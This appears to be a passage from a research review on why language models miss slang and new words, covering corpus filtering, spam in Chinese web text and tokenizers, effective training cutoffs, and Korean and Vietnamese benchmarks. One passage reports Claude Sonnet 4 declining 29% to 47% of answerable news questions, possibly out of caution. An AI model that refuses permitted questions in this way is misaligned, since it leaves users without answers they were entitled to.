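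Much of the text that the corpora do contain poorly reflects how people talk. The annotators thought that 51% of the C4 texts in which they found features of the variety were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to be written by a person. Others came from companies' social media accounts or from forum users who exaggerated the variety's grammar, as in "Dat be that real deal Hip Hop!" About 12% of the flagged documents in C4 shared a sequence of at least eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. The annotators also judged a quarter or more of the texts stereotyped or inappropriate for a model to produce, but they barely agreed on which ones.

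### Sixteen filters compared

Deas and colleagues then scored texts from RedPajama-v2 with 16 filters, including language detectors, toxicity filters and quality classifiers. The dialect classifier had assigned half of the texts to African American Language and the other half to White Mainstream English, in each case with a probability of at least 0.8. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the African American Language texts lower scores and would therefore remove more of them.

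This result is weaker than it looks. At probabilities above 0.8, fewer than a third of the flagged texts in C4 had any features of the variety. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, the filters may have given low scores to a lot of keyword spam, as they are meant to. The texts in the first group were also shorter, averaging 510 in length against 785, and both Gururangan and Lucy found that longer texts tend to score higher. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as reference text, so resemblance to an encyclopedia does not always count against the variety.

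A second experiment used texts of known origin. Eleven of the 16 filters scored transcribed conversations higher than both tweets and song lyrics, and 12 scored the tweets higher than the lyrics. The experiment had no matching texts in mainstream English for comparison. Deas and colleagues conclude that the sources may matter more than the filters, since transcripts of conversations rarely reach the crawl.

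### Does filtering cost a model vernacular?

There is a good case for filtering training text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) argues that the main value of filters is in removing bad text at scale, and that selecting a tiny elite corpus sacrifices diversity. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that German models trained repeatedly on a small filtered set did better than models trained once on a larger, less filtered mixture. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter Llama model gained more from filtered than from unfiltered Romanian text. The Romanian tests were translations of English ones on school subjects and common sense, though, so a model could do well on them without knowing any Romanian slang.

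The benefit of filtering may also shrink as models grow. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri (2026) trained models with a lot of computing power on a limited amount of text and found that the large ones did best with no filter, gaining even from text that would normally be rated poor. The German study, also using limited text, found that filtering helped at every model size tested. Mohri's result may therefore hold only at larger scales than the German study covered.

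None of these experiments measured vernacular. Gururangan, Lucy and Deas and their colleagues measured which texts filters favour or remove, without training a model on the filtered text. The closest evidence is the retraining experiment by Kandpal and colleagues, but they deleted every relevant document, while a filter usually leaves some. If slang followed the curve they found for BLOOM-176B, a filter that removed half of a word's uses would lower accuracy by about three points, and one that removed 99% would lower it by about twenty.

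Filtering could also help by removing keyword lists and clumsy imitations, which may leave a larger share of the text in a variety written by its speakers. To find out, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models on the same crawl, one with the filter and one without, and test both on defining words chosen by native speakers. The test should include some words that appear mostly on rejected pages, because a word that also has a Wikipedia entry would probably remain in the training text either way.

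## Why is usable Chinese web text scarce?

China has about a billion internet users, nearly a fifth of everyone online, as the New York Times columnist Li Yuan notes in *As China's Internet disappears, 'we lose parts of our collective memory'*. Yet only about one page in twenty in Common Crawl is mainly in Chinese, and a good deal of that text is spam.

### How much of the web is in Chinese?

In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) counted the pages in Common Crawl's plain-text files by main language. Chinese made up 5.19%, so a monthly crawl with about 20 terabytes of text contains about 1 terabyte of Chinese.

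Estimates of how much of the web is in Chinese differ by a factor of fifteen. *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026), from OBDILCI, an observatory that tracks languages online, gives two very different figures. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) gives a figure lower than both.

| Source | What it counts | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| OBDILCI, April 2026 | Pages on the whole web | 19.04% |
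| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Pages in Common Crawl | 5.19% |
| OBDILCI, April 2026 | Pages on the million most visited sites | 2.77% |
| W3Techs, August 2026 | Websites | 1.3% |

A website counts once however many pages it has, so a language can have a larger share of pages than of sites. If W3Techs and Common Crawl covered the same sites, the average Chinese site would have to supply about four times as many crawled pages as the average site overall. They don't, so the real ratio could be quite different.

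OBDILCI attributes the gap between its two figures to the list of most visited sites, whose sources favour the main European languages. The pattern is the same for Hindi, which accounts for 3.77% of all pages but 0.75% of pages on popular sites. The 19% figure is also uncertain, because nobody has a list of every web page, so the figure relies partly on estimates.

A fifth figure is probably a mistake. Ju and Ma (2024), in *大语言模型训练数据* ("Training data for large language models"), put Chinese at about 1.4% of Common Crawl. That is far below the direct count but very close to the share of websites, so they may have used the website figure instead.

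The addresses of crawled pages also suggest thin coverage of China. According to Common Crawl, China's domain, .cn, is not among the 16 most common in its archive, so it has supplied a smaller share of pages over the years than Spain's .es (0.75%). In early 2026, Asian country domains together supplied 8.89% of pages and European ones 29.70%. Domains are an imperfect measure of language, though, because many Chinese sites use .com and Chinese pages also come from Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore. Server location is imperfect too. W3Techs' *Distribution of content languages among websites that use China as server location* (2026) classes 32.8% of such sites as English.

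Researchers sometimes use a language's share of websites to predict how well models know its speakers. In *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) found that this share accounted for 44% of the variation in how well GPT-4o reproduced survey answers on social values across 21 pairs of country and language. They left out Mandarin, for which the error rate was unusually high. This measure would be hard to apply to Chinese anyway, which has 1.3% of websites but perhaps 19% of pages.

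### Platforms that crawlers cannot read

Much of the everyday Chinese missing from the crawl is in apps. WeChat combines private chat with public accounts, where people and companies publish articles. Douyin is the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, and Xiaohongshu (RedNote) is a network for sharing photos, tips and reviews. Many new expressions start or spread on these platforms, but crawlers cannot read private chats or posts behind a login. New slang therefore often reaches a corpus second-hand, when someone explains it on an open site such as Moegirlpedia.

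It is less clear who may train on the platforms' own text. Ju and Ma value social media posts for their slang, abbreviations and newly coined words, but warn that not all text on platforms such as Xiaohongshu is open for use. Even a company that runs a platform faces disputes over whether it needs users' consent to train on their posts and whether doing so invades their privacy.

Some of this text does reach open corpora such as CCI 2.0, which includes posts from public accounts. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence built CCI 2.0 with several companies and the support of government bodies. The corpus contains a little over 500 gigabytes, about 6% of the roughly 8 terabytes collected for it from the Chinese internet.

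A company that owns a social platform might have an advantage. ByteDance runs Douyin, and its Doubao-Seed-1.8 model did well in the Mouse test. Training on Douyin's comments could explain that result, though it is a guess that ByteDance used them. Moonshot AI has no social platform of comparable size, yet its Kimi-K2.5 led *CNeo-Bench*.

### An audit of Chinese web text

Crawlers can collect a lot of Chinese spam. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a way to measure this spam without processing a whole corpus. The method starts with a small sample, which for Common Crawl was 1% of the Chinese text, about 10 gigabytes per crawl.

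They then build a vocabulary from the sample with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which many developers use to divide text into tokens. BPE starts from very small units, joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring units into a new unit, and repeats. After many rounds, a phrase that keeps recurring word for word has become a single token, while a phrase that occurs once remains in pieces.

Next, a language model looks at each token together with web search results for it. The model labels the token as normal or as one of five kinds of pollution, namely adult content, online gambling, online games, online video and "anomalous" fragments. The final figure is

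pollution = occurrences of polluted tokens / occurrences of all tokens,

where only tokens with at least three Chinese characters count.

In the February 2026 crawl, pollution was 79.52%, with adult content alone at 68.72%. The share of pages that are spam could be much lower, because pollution is measured over tokens of three or more characters. Most Chinese words have one or two characters, so an ordinary article contributes few of these tokens, while a spam page can repeat the same long phrases hundreds of times. In a hypothetical sample of 100 pages, if 10 were spam with 200 such tokens each and 90 were articles with 10 each, pollution would be 2,000 / 2,900 = 69%.

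Spam and ordinary text can also share a page. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same Tsinghua University group, describes a page from a Chinese news site in the multilingual corpus mC4. Most of its text is normal, but gambling phrases fill the top and bottom, and one of them appears 67 times. A filter that drops the whole page also loses the news. The study put pollution at 2% to 3% of mC4's Chinese content, whereas the 2026 audit gives 25.41%, so the estimate depends heavily on how pollution is measured.

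Pollution in Common Crawl varied widely from year to year. It was 35% in 2021, 62% in 2022, 63% in 2023, 35% in 2024, 38% in 2025, and then 80%. Sampling error is unlikely to explain this, because the team estimates it at under 3% for samples of this size. Simulated labelling mistakes changed the totals by at most 1.55 points. But each figure comes from a single February crawl, so a few large networks of spam sites entering or leaving the crawl could cause such jumps without much change in the Chinese web as a whole.

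A BPE vocabulary built from Chinese text contained 76,404 polluted tokens, while one built from English text contained only 413. Zhang and colleagues warn against concluding that the English web is cleaner, because English spam phrases consist of several words separated by spaces and the method mostly picks up single words.

### What cleaning removes

The audit also covered 11 open corpora, or their Chinese parts, with pollution from 0.50% to 83.38%.

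| Corpus | How its builders made it | Pollution (%) | Largest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | From Common Crawl, as raw text for others to filter | 83.38 | Adult content |
| mC4 | From Common Crawl, with simple filters | 25.41 | Gambling |
| HPLT | From Common Crawl and the Internet Archive, filtered | 4.95 | Adult content |
| CulturaX | From mC4 and OSCAR, filtered further | 3.36 | Gambling |
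| ChineseWebText | From Common Crawl, with a quality score for each text | 2.35 | Anomalous |
| ROOTS | From OSCAR and hand-picked sources | 2.02 | Anomalous |
| WanJuan, MAP-CC, SkyPile, CCI3, WuDao | Chinese projects with selected sources or stricter filters | 0.50 to 0.75 | Anomalous |

Cleaning evidently reduces pollution, but it also removes much of the text. CulturaX combines releases of the two most polluted corpora, yet cleaning brought its pollution down to 3.36%. The cleaner version of ChineseWebText has 0.50% pollution instead of 2.35%, but it is 600 gigabytes instead of 1.42 terabytes.

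Fixed lists of banned words would not filter out polluted text. Of 106,671 polluted tokens in the 11 corpora, 96.4% appeared in only one corpus, and gambling sites keep changing their names. Some names also combine harmless words. For example, the Chinese words for "Philippines" and "apply for a PhD" together form a gambling brand.

Nobody has measured how much slang filters remove along with spam, but the definitions of polluted text give some cause for concern. The 2025 study counts a token as polluted if it is "undesirable, uncommon, or useless" by the standards of mainstream Chinese, and much slang is uncommon in that sense. The 2026 audit labels *lao siji* ("old driver") as adult content because it can mean someone who knows where to find pornography, though people also use it for anyone with long experience of something. It also counts the name of the popular game *Honor of Kings* as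 pollution. The audit only labels these strings, but a developer who filtered with such labels would lose ordinary talk about games and some slang.

The shortage is worse for Cantonese, a regional variety. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) searched every Common Crawl release from 2013 to 2025, scored the documents for quality, and kept 31,505 of 477,298 Cantonese documents (6.6%) and 141,230 of 2,500,553 in standard written Chinese (5.6%). The similar rates suggest that the scoring didn't particularly penalise Cantonese, which was already scarce before filtering. The remaining Cantonese pages contain about 42 million tokens, 5.4% of a 784-million-token corpus. Only web novels contained continuous Cantonese passages of tens of thousands of tokens.

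### Spam in GPT-4o's vocabulary

A model's vocabulary is public even when its training text is secret, because users need it to count tokens. OpenAI built GPT-4o's vocabulary of about 200,000 entries with byte-pair encoding (BPE), so a long Chinese phrase has its own entry only if it was among the most frequent strings in the text OpenAI used.

Zhang and colleagues had six experts label every token in GPT-4o's vocabulary with more than two Chinese characters. They classed 773 of these tokens (46.6%) as polluted, including 459 for gambling and 219 for adult content. Typical polluted tokens mean "everyday lottery" or "watch online". OpenAI used the same vocabulary for later models, including GPT-5.

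| Vocabulary | Polluted long Chinese tokens | Share of all long Chinese tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.1 | 773 | 46.6 |
| Qwen2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 | 48 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 17 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3 | 6 | 5.77 |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 0 | 0 |

The shares imply that DeepSeek's vocabulary has about 10,000 long Chinese tokens and GPT-4o's about 1,660. DeepSeek's developers therefore had text in which far more ordinary Chinese phrases were frequent enough to become tokens, or they cleaned their text better, or both. The zero for GPT-4 is weaker evidence of clean text, because its older vocabulary may have few long Chinese tokens of any kind. Llama 3's vocabulary has only about 100 long Chinese tokens.

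GPT-4o's vocabulary is evidence about the text OpenAI used to build it, but OpenAI may have trained the model on different text, since developers can build a vocabulary first and filter the corpus afterwards. GPT-4o's difficulty with polluted tokens is consistent with that order. It correctly explained 88% of the normal long tokens but only 44% of the polluted ones, and it failed to repeat nearly half of the polluted ones when asked. A model that had read these phrases millions of times should at least be able to copy them.

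Zhang and colleagues instead think that the phrases were common in pretraining but absent from the later assistant training. They note that GPT-4o tends to answer a polluted token with related polluted tokens, so these must have appeared together somewhere in its training data. Both explanations may be partly right if a filter removed much of the spam but left some.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to estimate how much spam the training text contained. BPE adds the most frequent strings first, so a token's position in the vocabulary roughly indicates its frequency rank, and Zipf's law then gives an approximate frequency. They fitted this relationship on open corpora and applied it to token 185,946, the name of a Japanese adult film actress. They estimate that pages related to her make up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese pretraining text. They tested the method by adding spam to open corpora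 until similar tokens appeared, but only OpenAI could check the estimate itself, which the study's title describes as speculation.

The vocabulary matters for slang mainly because it suggests that OpenAI's Chinese text came largely from the open web, where gambling and pornography sites repeat the same phrases many times. Chat messages and posts from the big platforms would presumably have produced a different list of frequent phrases.

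### Pages that have vanished

On 22 May 2024, the blogger He Jiayan claimed in a WeChat essay titled "The Chinese Internet is Collapsing" that almost all Chinese web content from before the smartphone era had disappeared. By the next day the essay was gone, and WeChat displayed a notice that it violated regulations. The China Media Project published a partial translation.

He Jiayan searched for Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, on the Chinese search engine Baidu and limited the dates to the seven years up to May 2005. Baidu returned one result, which was actually an article from 2021. Google and Bing returned only a handful. Searches for other founders and for pop stars gave similar results, and He Jiayan concluded in the essay that over 99.9999% of the content from that time on sites such as NetEase, Sohu and the Tianya forum was gone.

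Yuan repeated some of the searches on Baidu for The New York Times. She found no results for Jack Ma, three for Pony Ma of Tencent and seven for Liu Chuanzhi of Lenovo. Baidu returned nine pages of results for the year after the Sichuan earthquake of May 2008, which killed over 69,000 people. Most of these results came from the central government and the state broadcaster. She could find more by adding the names of journalists and their organisations.

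A search engine with a date filter is a poor measure of what still exists. The filter depends on accurate dates for when pages first appeared, but Baidu's only result for Jack Ma in a search ending in 2005 was an article from 2021 that Baidu had dated to May 2024. If a site moved its old articles to new addresses, or never dated them, the filter could miss them all. Search engines also leave out many pages that are still online, and censors closely control Baidu's results for senior leaders, which may be why Yuan found nothing from those years about Xi Jinping. Her check used the same engine and the same kind of filter, so it confirms that the searches return almost nothing but doesn't show that the pages are gone, and the figure of 99.9999% has no real basis.

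Better evidence supports a smaller decline. China's internet regulator reported that the number of websites in the country fell from 5.3 million in 2017 to 3.9 million in 2023, a drop of about a quarter. W3Techs' figure for the Chinese-language share of all websites fell from 4.3% in 2013 to 1.3% about a decade later, though part of that drop may reflect growth in other languages.

The essay and Yuan's column offer several plausible reasons. Companies close unprofitable sites and earn nothing from keeping archives, and China has no equivalent of the Internet Archive. Censors delete posts, and platforms have an incentive to delete more than the censors require. Some people hide their old posts because nationalists search them for offences. In 2021, Yuan lost her account on Weibo, a microblogging site, along with thousands of posts spanning a decade, some about everyday life.

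Deleted pages can survive in a corpus if a crawler copied them in time. Common Crawl has collected pages since 2008, but its early crawls included few from Asia. Asian country domains together supplied 0.81% of its pages in 2015, about a tenth of their share in 2026. The archive therefore probably holds little from Chinese forums of the 2000s, even those that stayed online for years. This gap would mainly affect what models know about older slang and the origins of memes, and would do little to explain why they miss recent expressions.

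### What developers disclose

All of this describes the open supply of Chinese text, but the amount that reaches a given model mostly has to be inferred. Ju and Ma write that the developers of Chinese models such as Qwen and Baichuan treat nearly all their training data as a trade secret. *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (2025) collects what the technical reports disclose. Common Crawl supplied 80% of the text for Yi-1.5. Chinese and English web pages made up 86% of the text for InternLM2, and most of its web pages came from Common Crawl. DeepSeek's reports on V3 and R1 are "extremely terse" on the subject.

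A Mozilla Foundation study cited by Common Crawl found that at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 used filtered versions of Common Crawl's archive. The strongest Chinese models of 2026 may depend on it less, because their developers could have bought or licensed other text or used their own.

Kimi-K2.5 may have beaten GPT-5.1 on Chinese slang because Moonshot AI had text that OpenAI lacked. The scores can't confirm this, because a developer could gain a similar lead from public pages alone by filtering the Chinese part of the crawl more carefully or giving it more weight in training.

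## Why do models lag on words coined shortly before their cutoff?

Even a complete crawl of the public web would contain little about a word coined last month, because people have had little time to write about it. Text about a new word keeps appearing for years as users repeat it in posts and comments, journalists explain it, and volunteers write wiki entries. A few words eventually reach a dictionary. A word coined shortly before a model's cutoff can therefore be too rare in the training text for the model to recall.

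Suppose developers collect 50 mentions of a new word for every month that people use it. A word that is two months old at the cutoff would have 100 mentions in the corpus, and a word that is two years old would have 1,200, not counting any dictionary entry or explainer. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on trivia rose by about ten points for each tenfold increase in documents. At that rate, twelve times as many mentions would add about eleven points (10 × log₁₀ 12).

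Most new words start in a small group, so they get fewer mentions in their first months than later, and explainers usually appear only after outsiders notice them. If text about a word built up at a steady rate, a word coined two years before the cutoff would have twelve times as much as one coined two months before. The gap is probably wider for words that spread, and it is narrower for words that people drop after one season.

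### How researchers measure an effective cutoff

A stated cutoff is the date of the newest text in a corpus, and it gives no information about how much of the corpus is that recent. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the idea of an effective cutoff and a way to measure it. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and checked which month's versions each model predicted best. Their measure was perplexity,

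perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where N is the number of text pieces and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. If a model gives every piece a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, and better predictions lower it. The month with the lowest average perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

The Pythia models had their lowest perplexity on Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the copy in their training corpus. The corpus includes that copy three times. For RedPajama, which includes a copy from March 2023, perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019, nearly four years earlier.

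Cheng and colleagues searched the training text and found two reasons for the lag. First, a new release of Common Crawl contains many old pages. A 2023 crawl includes copies of Wikipedia articles that date back to 2016, often on other websites. Second, software for removing duplicates misses copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers, so old versions accumulate. Over 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's corpus matched versions from before 2023.

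Older pages also have more chances to enter the archive. Suppose each monthly crawl has a 5% chance of picking up a given page. The chance that the archive contains the page is then about 10% after two months and 71% after two years. Site closures reduce this advantage, but a page published in the last weeks before a cutoff has had only one or two chances to be crawled.

An effective cutoff in 2019 means that a model's knowledge of these articles most closely matches their 2019 versions, though the model may still have later knowledge. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which developers of proprietary models often withhold.

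*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) avoided that problem by asking models questions. A language model drafted about 8,400 questions from news reports of 2021 to 2025. The team checked them by hand and kept 1,713 that nobody could have answered reliably before the event, such as the date of an actor's death. That left roughly seven questions a week. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 2, and the team used a statistical procedure to find dates when the average score dropped sharply.

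| Model (tested in 2025) | Stated cutoff | Dates of the drops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2023 |

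The last drop often comes a few months before the stated cutoff, and ten months before it for gpt-oss-120b. Asking a model for its cutoff is no substitute for measuring this drop, as gpt-oss-120b wrongly answered September 2021.

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the early drops reflect separate phases of training. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events between then and December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. But at least twelve models from nine developers show their first drop in February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have ended a training phase in the same month, so the questions may become harder from that month. Some of the drop may also come from caution, because the prompt told models not to speculate. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 29% of the questions in the first period and 47% in the second.

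News events are also easier for models to learn than slang. The stories behind these questions each appeared in an average of ten outlets within a day, while it may take months before ten pages explain a new slang word. The effective cutoff for slang is therefore probably earlier than for news.

### Dating 4,271 Korean words

To test this on vocabulary, researchers need to know when each word appeared. In *KoAGE* (October 2026), Kim and colleagues dated 4,271 Korean neologisms. Most came from books by lexicographers, and the team found the rest with software. The software searched 12.8 million documents, including newspapers, chat messages and video comments, along with search results from Naver, Korea's main search engine. It looked for phrases like "the neologism X", strings missing from dictionaries, and patterns that form new words, such as the ending *-rini* (from *eorini*, "child"),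 which turns a hobby into a word for a beginner at it. Language models then judged the most promising candidates. A human annotator checked 200 of the accepted candidates and agreed with 95.5% of the decisions.

For a word without a recorded date, the team took the earliest use with the right meaning in its documents or in the first 200 search results from Naver's news and from its blogs. If this date is wrong, it is too late, since people may have used the word earlier in places the search did not reach. In an early check of 100 words, a person found an older use for 16, which led the team to search deeper. Searching 1,000 results for a sample of 200 words still turned up an earlier use for about 15%, and the dates from 200 results were about half a year late on average. When lexicographers had also dated a word, their date was within a year of the team's 90% of the time.

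Models look better on new words than they are when those words are dated later than they first circulated. If a word dated to 2025 had been circulating since 2023, a model with a 2024 cutoff could have read it, but a correct definition would count as knowledge of a word from after the cutoff. The true drop for recent words is therefore probably somewhat steeper than the measured one.

### What 21 models knew

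The definition test used the 2,504 words from 2020 or later. The table gives average scores for words from before and after each model's cutoff. If a developer had not published a cutoff, the team used the model's release date.

| Average score (%, October 2026) | 13 proprietary models, before cutoff | 13 proprietary models, after cutoff | 8 open-weight models, before cutoff | 8 open-weight models, after cutoff |
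|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact definition from the word alone | 34.7 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 1.1 |
| Exact definition with one sentence | 51.7 | 31.2 | 31.4 | 15.3 |
| Right word out of four | 91.1 | 83.3 | 76.5 | 59.8 |

Adding one sentence raised the proprietary models' scores by about 20 points for words from both before and after the cutoff. These models averaged above 80% on the choice test even for words from after the cutoff, though GPT-3.5 Turbo scored as low as 63%.

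Models probably got most of the 11.1% by working out meanings from the words' parts. Proprietary models defined 19.5% of the later words whose parts make the meaning clear, but only 1.9% of those whose parts don't. Limiting the test to words that first appeared at least a year after the cutoff barely changed the score, so the result doesn't depend on words dated close to the cutoff.

Kim and colleagues also followed five models year by year and found that each defined only 13% to 30% of the words from its own cutoff year. Four other models with stated cutoffs scored under 5%. These figures may understate what the models learned before their cutoffs, because the cutoff year includes words that appeared afterward. Gemini 3 Flash has a cutoff of January 2025, so nearly all the words of 2025 are newer than its training text. GPT-5 is a fairer test because its cutoff is September 2024, and it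 defined 30% of the words from that year.

The scores for earlier years are better evidence of the lag. This table covers the words the team collected from the web, not those from the lexicographers' books.

| Year of first known use | Words | GPT-4o (cutoff October 2023) | GPT-5 (September 2024) | Claude Sonnet 5 (January 2026) | GPT-5.6 sol (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 100 | 37% | 65% | 58% | 69% |
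| 2021 | 59 | 15% | 58% | 42% | 64% |
| 2022 | 68 | 7% | 46% | 34% | 56% |
| 2023 | 72 | 17% | 35% | 32% | 56% |
| 2024 | 98 | 8% | 28% | 30% | 57% |
| 2025 | 183 | 3% | 23% | 26% | 42% |
| 2026 | 153 | 4% | 24% | 16% | 26% |

GPT-5 defined 28% of the words from 2024, only slightly more than the 23% for 2025 and 24% for 2026, whose words it had to decode or guess. It evidently learned few of 2024's words from its training text from early that year. Claude Sonnet 5 had almost a full year of training text from after the start of 2025 but defined only 26% of that year's words, compared with 58% of those from 2020.

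Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-5.6 sol helps to rule out the possibility that newer words are just harder, because both models answered the same questions and their cutoffs are 17 months apart. GPT-5.6 sol scored 4 points higher than GPT-5 on words from 2020 and 2 points higher on words from 2026, but 21 points higher on words from 2023 and 29 on words from 2024. If it were simply a better model, it should have gained about as much on the old words. GPT-5's training text could have included at least nine months of writing about the 2023 words, so the extra text from after its cutoff seems to have mattered a great deal. The pattern is weaker for words from the lexicographers' books, where the gains ran from 4 points for 2020 to 10 for 2024.

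The team also counted how many of its own documents mentioned each word up to a model's cutoff year. The median was 6 documents for words up to a year old, 7 for those two to four years old, and 14 for older ones. Among words of similar age, models did better on those with more mentions. But among words with the same number of mentions, each additional year of age was still associated with a score 3.5 points higher. This may be partly because the team's documents mostly end in 2024, so the counts miss much of what people wrote about the newest words. There may also be more texts explaining older words, and the counts don't distinguish these from other mentions.

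The age effect is larger than the illustration of 50 mentions a month would predict. At that rate, a word from mid-2020 would have had about 3.4 times as many mentions by February 2026 as one from mid-2024, which corresponds to a gap of about five points on the trivia curve. GPT-5.6 sol's actual gap between those two years was 12 points on the web-collected words and 30 points on the lexicographers' words. The pandemic may explain part of the difference, because it filled the 2020 lists with health terms that newspapers repeated constantly.

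### The same decline in other tests

*KoNeoBench* (September 2026) shows a similar decline. Lee and colleagues grouped their newspaper words by year and found that nearly all of the nine models defined more recent words less well when given only the word. Adding an example sentence raised the average score from 5.9 to 7.2 out of 10 and made the decline smaller. These results are only partly independent of *KoAGE*, because many of its words come from the same series of annual surveys that *KoNeoBench* uses. The web-collected words in *KoAGE* are therefore the better check.

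*KoNeoBench* takes its dates from Naver's news archive, so a word used on forums for two years before it appeared in the news counts as new. Models may therefore have been trained on more text containing some of the "recent" words than the dates suggest.

The lag is only part of the difficulty. The words in *KoNeoBench* date from 2024 or earlier, but GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the test, picked the correct masked word from the options only 66% of the time. Most of the models' wrong choices were other plausible neologisms. GPT-5.4 also scored only 50 out of 100 at recovering the source words of blends and abbreviations, on a measure that penalises both missing and extra words. Linguistics students did better than GPT-5.4 on both tasks, though the model beat people at assigning technical terms to their fields.

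Tests from 2024 had already found that models struggle with new English words. *NEO-BENCH* tests whether models can define 2,505 neologisms, translate them and fill them into sentences. *SLANG* tests whether models can explain 408 Urban Dictionary entries from after the models' cutoffs. Unlike *KoAGE*, neither separates the words by each model's own cutoff, so they can show that new words are hard but show little about how long the lag lasts.

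*NewTerm* (Deng, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) draws 300 terms a year from additions to the Cambridge, Collins and Oxford dictionaries. Models answered each multiple-choice question twice, with and without the term's meaning. Accuracy was 26 points lower on average without it. ChatGPT, for example, took "tall relative", which means an influential patron, to mean a relative who is physically tall. In other errors, it ignored the new term and answered from the rest of the sentence.

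To estimate how many terms newer models had learned, Deng and colleagues then checked whether the models' guesses at the meaning had moved closer to the dictionary's. Of the 300 terms on the 2022 list, the GPT models had learned an estimated 67, Llama 38 and Claude 36, although the newest versions had cutoffs in 2023. For the 2023 list, the estimates were 44, 25 and 25. The models learned partly different terms, which suggests that chance differences between corpora matter when a term is rare.

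The dictionary dates are a weak guide to a word's age, because editors often add a word long after people start using it, and some additions are old words that earlier editions missed. GPT-4's June 2023 version, with a cutoff of September 2021, scored 67% on the 2022 terms and 76% on the 2023 terms. Exposure can't explain the difference, since both lists came out after the cutoff. *NewTerm* is therefore better evidence that models struggle with unfamiliar terms than that they struggle with recent ones.

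### When a model knows the new answer and gives the old one

More text about a new fact may not be enough for a model to learn it if far more text supports the old one. In July 2025 Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34 and abolished its districts. The commune of Hòa Hiệp, for example, moved from Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu province to Ho Chi Minh City. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) uses this reform to test thousands of facts that changed on a single known date.

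Results reported in November 2026 covered 67 models. Twenty counted as having learned about the 2025 reorganisation because they gave the new province for at least half of the affected communes when the question mentioned the reorganisation. When the question asked only which province a commune was in, 14 of these 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of answers. Most of them usually gave the old province with no hint that it was out of date. Adding "as of" and a recent month to the question raised six models to 100%. The models had evidently learned the new provinces but gave the old ones by default.

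The date helped less when it was in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a model. With extended reasoning off, 10 of 12 models given today's date this way still gave only the old province 68% to 100% of the time. Naming the reform could also prompt lucky guesses, so a date is the safer cue. Three models that failed the knowledge test answered 19% to 43% of questions correctly when the reform was named, but at most 8% when only a date was given.

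Phan and Nguyen suggest that the old map may dominate because older text about it is abundant and effective cutoffs often fall before stated ones, but they did not measure any training data. The wording of the questions may also contribute, since an address that names an abolished district may imply the old map. When they used only the communes' new names, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 mostly answered with the new province first, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform. Wording may explain much of the default to the old map for some models, but little of it for DeepSeek.

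Models knew the reform's main points much better than its details. GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 could name the successor of every abolished province without any cue, but even when the question mentioned the reform, they gave the right new commune for only 40%, 65% and 46% of renamed communes, respectively. News reports repeated the list of new provinces many times, while the new name of any one commune probably appears on few pages.

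The same default may affect old words with new meanings. *KoAGE* and *KoNeoBench* leave these words out because it is hard to establish when a new meaning appeared. Including a date in the question is less likely to help with them than with provinces. For example, both senses of the Chinese "fish farming" are current, so only the surrounding sentence can show which one a writer means.

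## What narrows the gap?

Users can already get better answers by adding an example sentence, a country, a date or a few solved examples to the question. These additions do little when a word is rare in the model's training text and the sentence around it gives few clues. The model then needs more text about the word, either with the question or during training.

### Looking the word up

Most chatbots can search the web before they answer, which gets around their training cutoff. In *KoAGE*, Kim and colleagues gave three models the search tools made by their developers and asked them to define Korean words newer than their training text. The table covers the 46 words newer than all three models' cutoffs.

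| Exact definitions (%, October 2026) | Word alone | With one sentence | With web search | Searches per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 sol | 22 | 41 | 72 | 0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11 | 41 | 63 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 15 | 17 | 52 | 0.4 |

Search raised GPT-5.6 sol's score by 50 points, while one sentence raised it by 19. The test had only 46 words, so each score could easily be off by 13 points in either direction, but both gains are larger than that. Another 17% to 22% of the definitions were partly right.

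For nine of the 46 words, none of the three models gave an exact definition, even with search. At least one model defined two of those nine from an example sentence, so search and context help with partly different words. The experiment did not combine the two, but a user can by pasting in the whole sentence and turning on search.

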